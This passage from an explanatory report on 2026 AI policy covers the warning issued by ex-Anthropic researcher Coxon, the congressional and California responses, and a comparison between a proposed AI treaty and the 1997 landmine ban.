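Coxon's history also has elements of both explanations. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an influential warning about AI, while at school. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided on his own to leave Anthropic and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at safety nonprofits quickly amplified his post.

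How much help Coxon had is in dispute. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes a Pirate Wires report that a communications firm with clients in AI safety tried to book an interview for him on 9 September. That day, Coxon told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. He later told the Washington Post that no organisation had helped to promote the announcement before he posted it, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account. The booking email was sent the day after he posted the announcement, so it doesn't contradict what he told the Washington Post, and it doesn't show that his warning was insincere.

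Senator Ted Cruz's reaction suggests that warnings can accumulate. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that Cruz called Coxon's thread "highly concerning" and said it reminded him of an interview a year earlier in which Elon Musk had put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Cruz might not have raised the subject that week without Coxon's post, but he had already been thinking about it.

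#### Which explanation holds up better?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a pressing problem, a ready-made proposal and favourable politics come together. The evidence from California fits his account. Events made AI urgent, and Newsom could act within days because legislators had already written and passed the bills. Advocates probably had more influence on which measures were available than on when politicians wanted them.

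Congress faced the same incidents and had several proposals, but the politics were unfavourable. Common Dreams reported that Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would make developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September it was unclear whether they could even introduce the bill before the election. Trump opposed regulation, and the House left Washington to campaign although more than 100 Democrats had asked to stay.

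The extreme warnings may also have put off some legislators. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The legislator supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from learning the subject.

In November, voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of the clearest new limits on the industry therefore came from disputes about buildings, power and water. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress had still passed no safeguards for frontier AI by 4 December.

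### The campaign against landmines

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, where each step from advocacy to policy is easier to document. Governments had long treated mines as ordinary weapons that armies needed to defend borders and slow attackers. In 1992, six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which focused instead on what mines did to people. Many victims were farmers and children, and mines kept injuring them for years after a war ended.

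Campaigners answered the military argument for mines. In 1996, the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of how mines had performed in past wars. It concluded that their limited military value did not justify the harm they caused, and serving and retired officers from several countries endorsed its findings. This made it easier for defence ministers to accept the humanitarian case.

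Civil society's role in the official text is also well documented. After UN talks failed to produce a ban in May 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate one themselves. The campaign attended as an observer when those states agreed the text in Oslo. More than 160 countries have joined the treaty, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Civil society still helps check compliance through an annual report, the *Landmine Monitor*.

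| Condition | Landmines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small and middle powers as sponsors | Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and others | Finland and Norway launched the 22 leaders' statement |
| A clear prohibition | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer of one type of weapon | Clear for some uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons; less so for superintelligence |
| Visible victims | Thousands of people killed or maimed every year | People harmed by chatbots or surveillance; nobody known to have died from a loss of control |
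| Easy verification | Stockpiles can be counted, and new mines leave injuries and fragments | Developers can train and test a model in private |
| Cost of giving it up | Low for most armies | High for places that depend on AI investment |

AI meets the first condition and part of the second. "Ban superintelligence" is as easy to understand as "ban landmines", but an engineer may not know in advance whether a model will fall under the ban, whereas a soldier knows what a landmine is.

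California's laws of September 2026 suggest how much visible victims matter. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed rules about who may audit AI systems, but they don't require frontier developers to have an audit. The next day, he signed a law that does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Bereaved families had made the danger of chatbots to children concrete. The chatbot rules may also have faced weaker opposition, so victims may not be the whole explanation.

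Common Dreams reports that Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, expects governments to do nothing until AI starts killing people. Landmine campaigners could point politicians to people who had already lost limbs, but campaigners against loss of control of AI are trying to prevent the first victims, so they have to rely on near misses and warnings.

The cost of restraint is another obstacle. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Few governments had anything comparable to lose by giving up landmines.

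Even the landmine ban has proved reversible. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, and all five have since left. They knew what mines do to civilians but decided they might need them anyway. A government that had accepted limits on AI could likewise abandon them if it came to fear a rival that had not accepted such limits.
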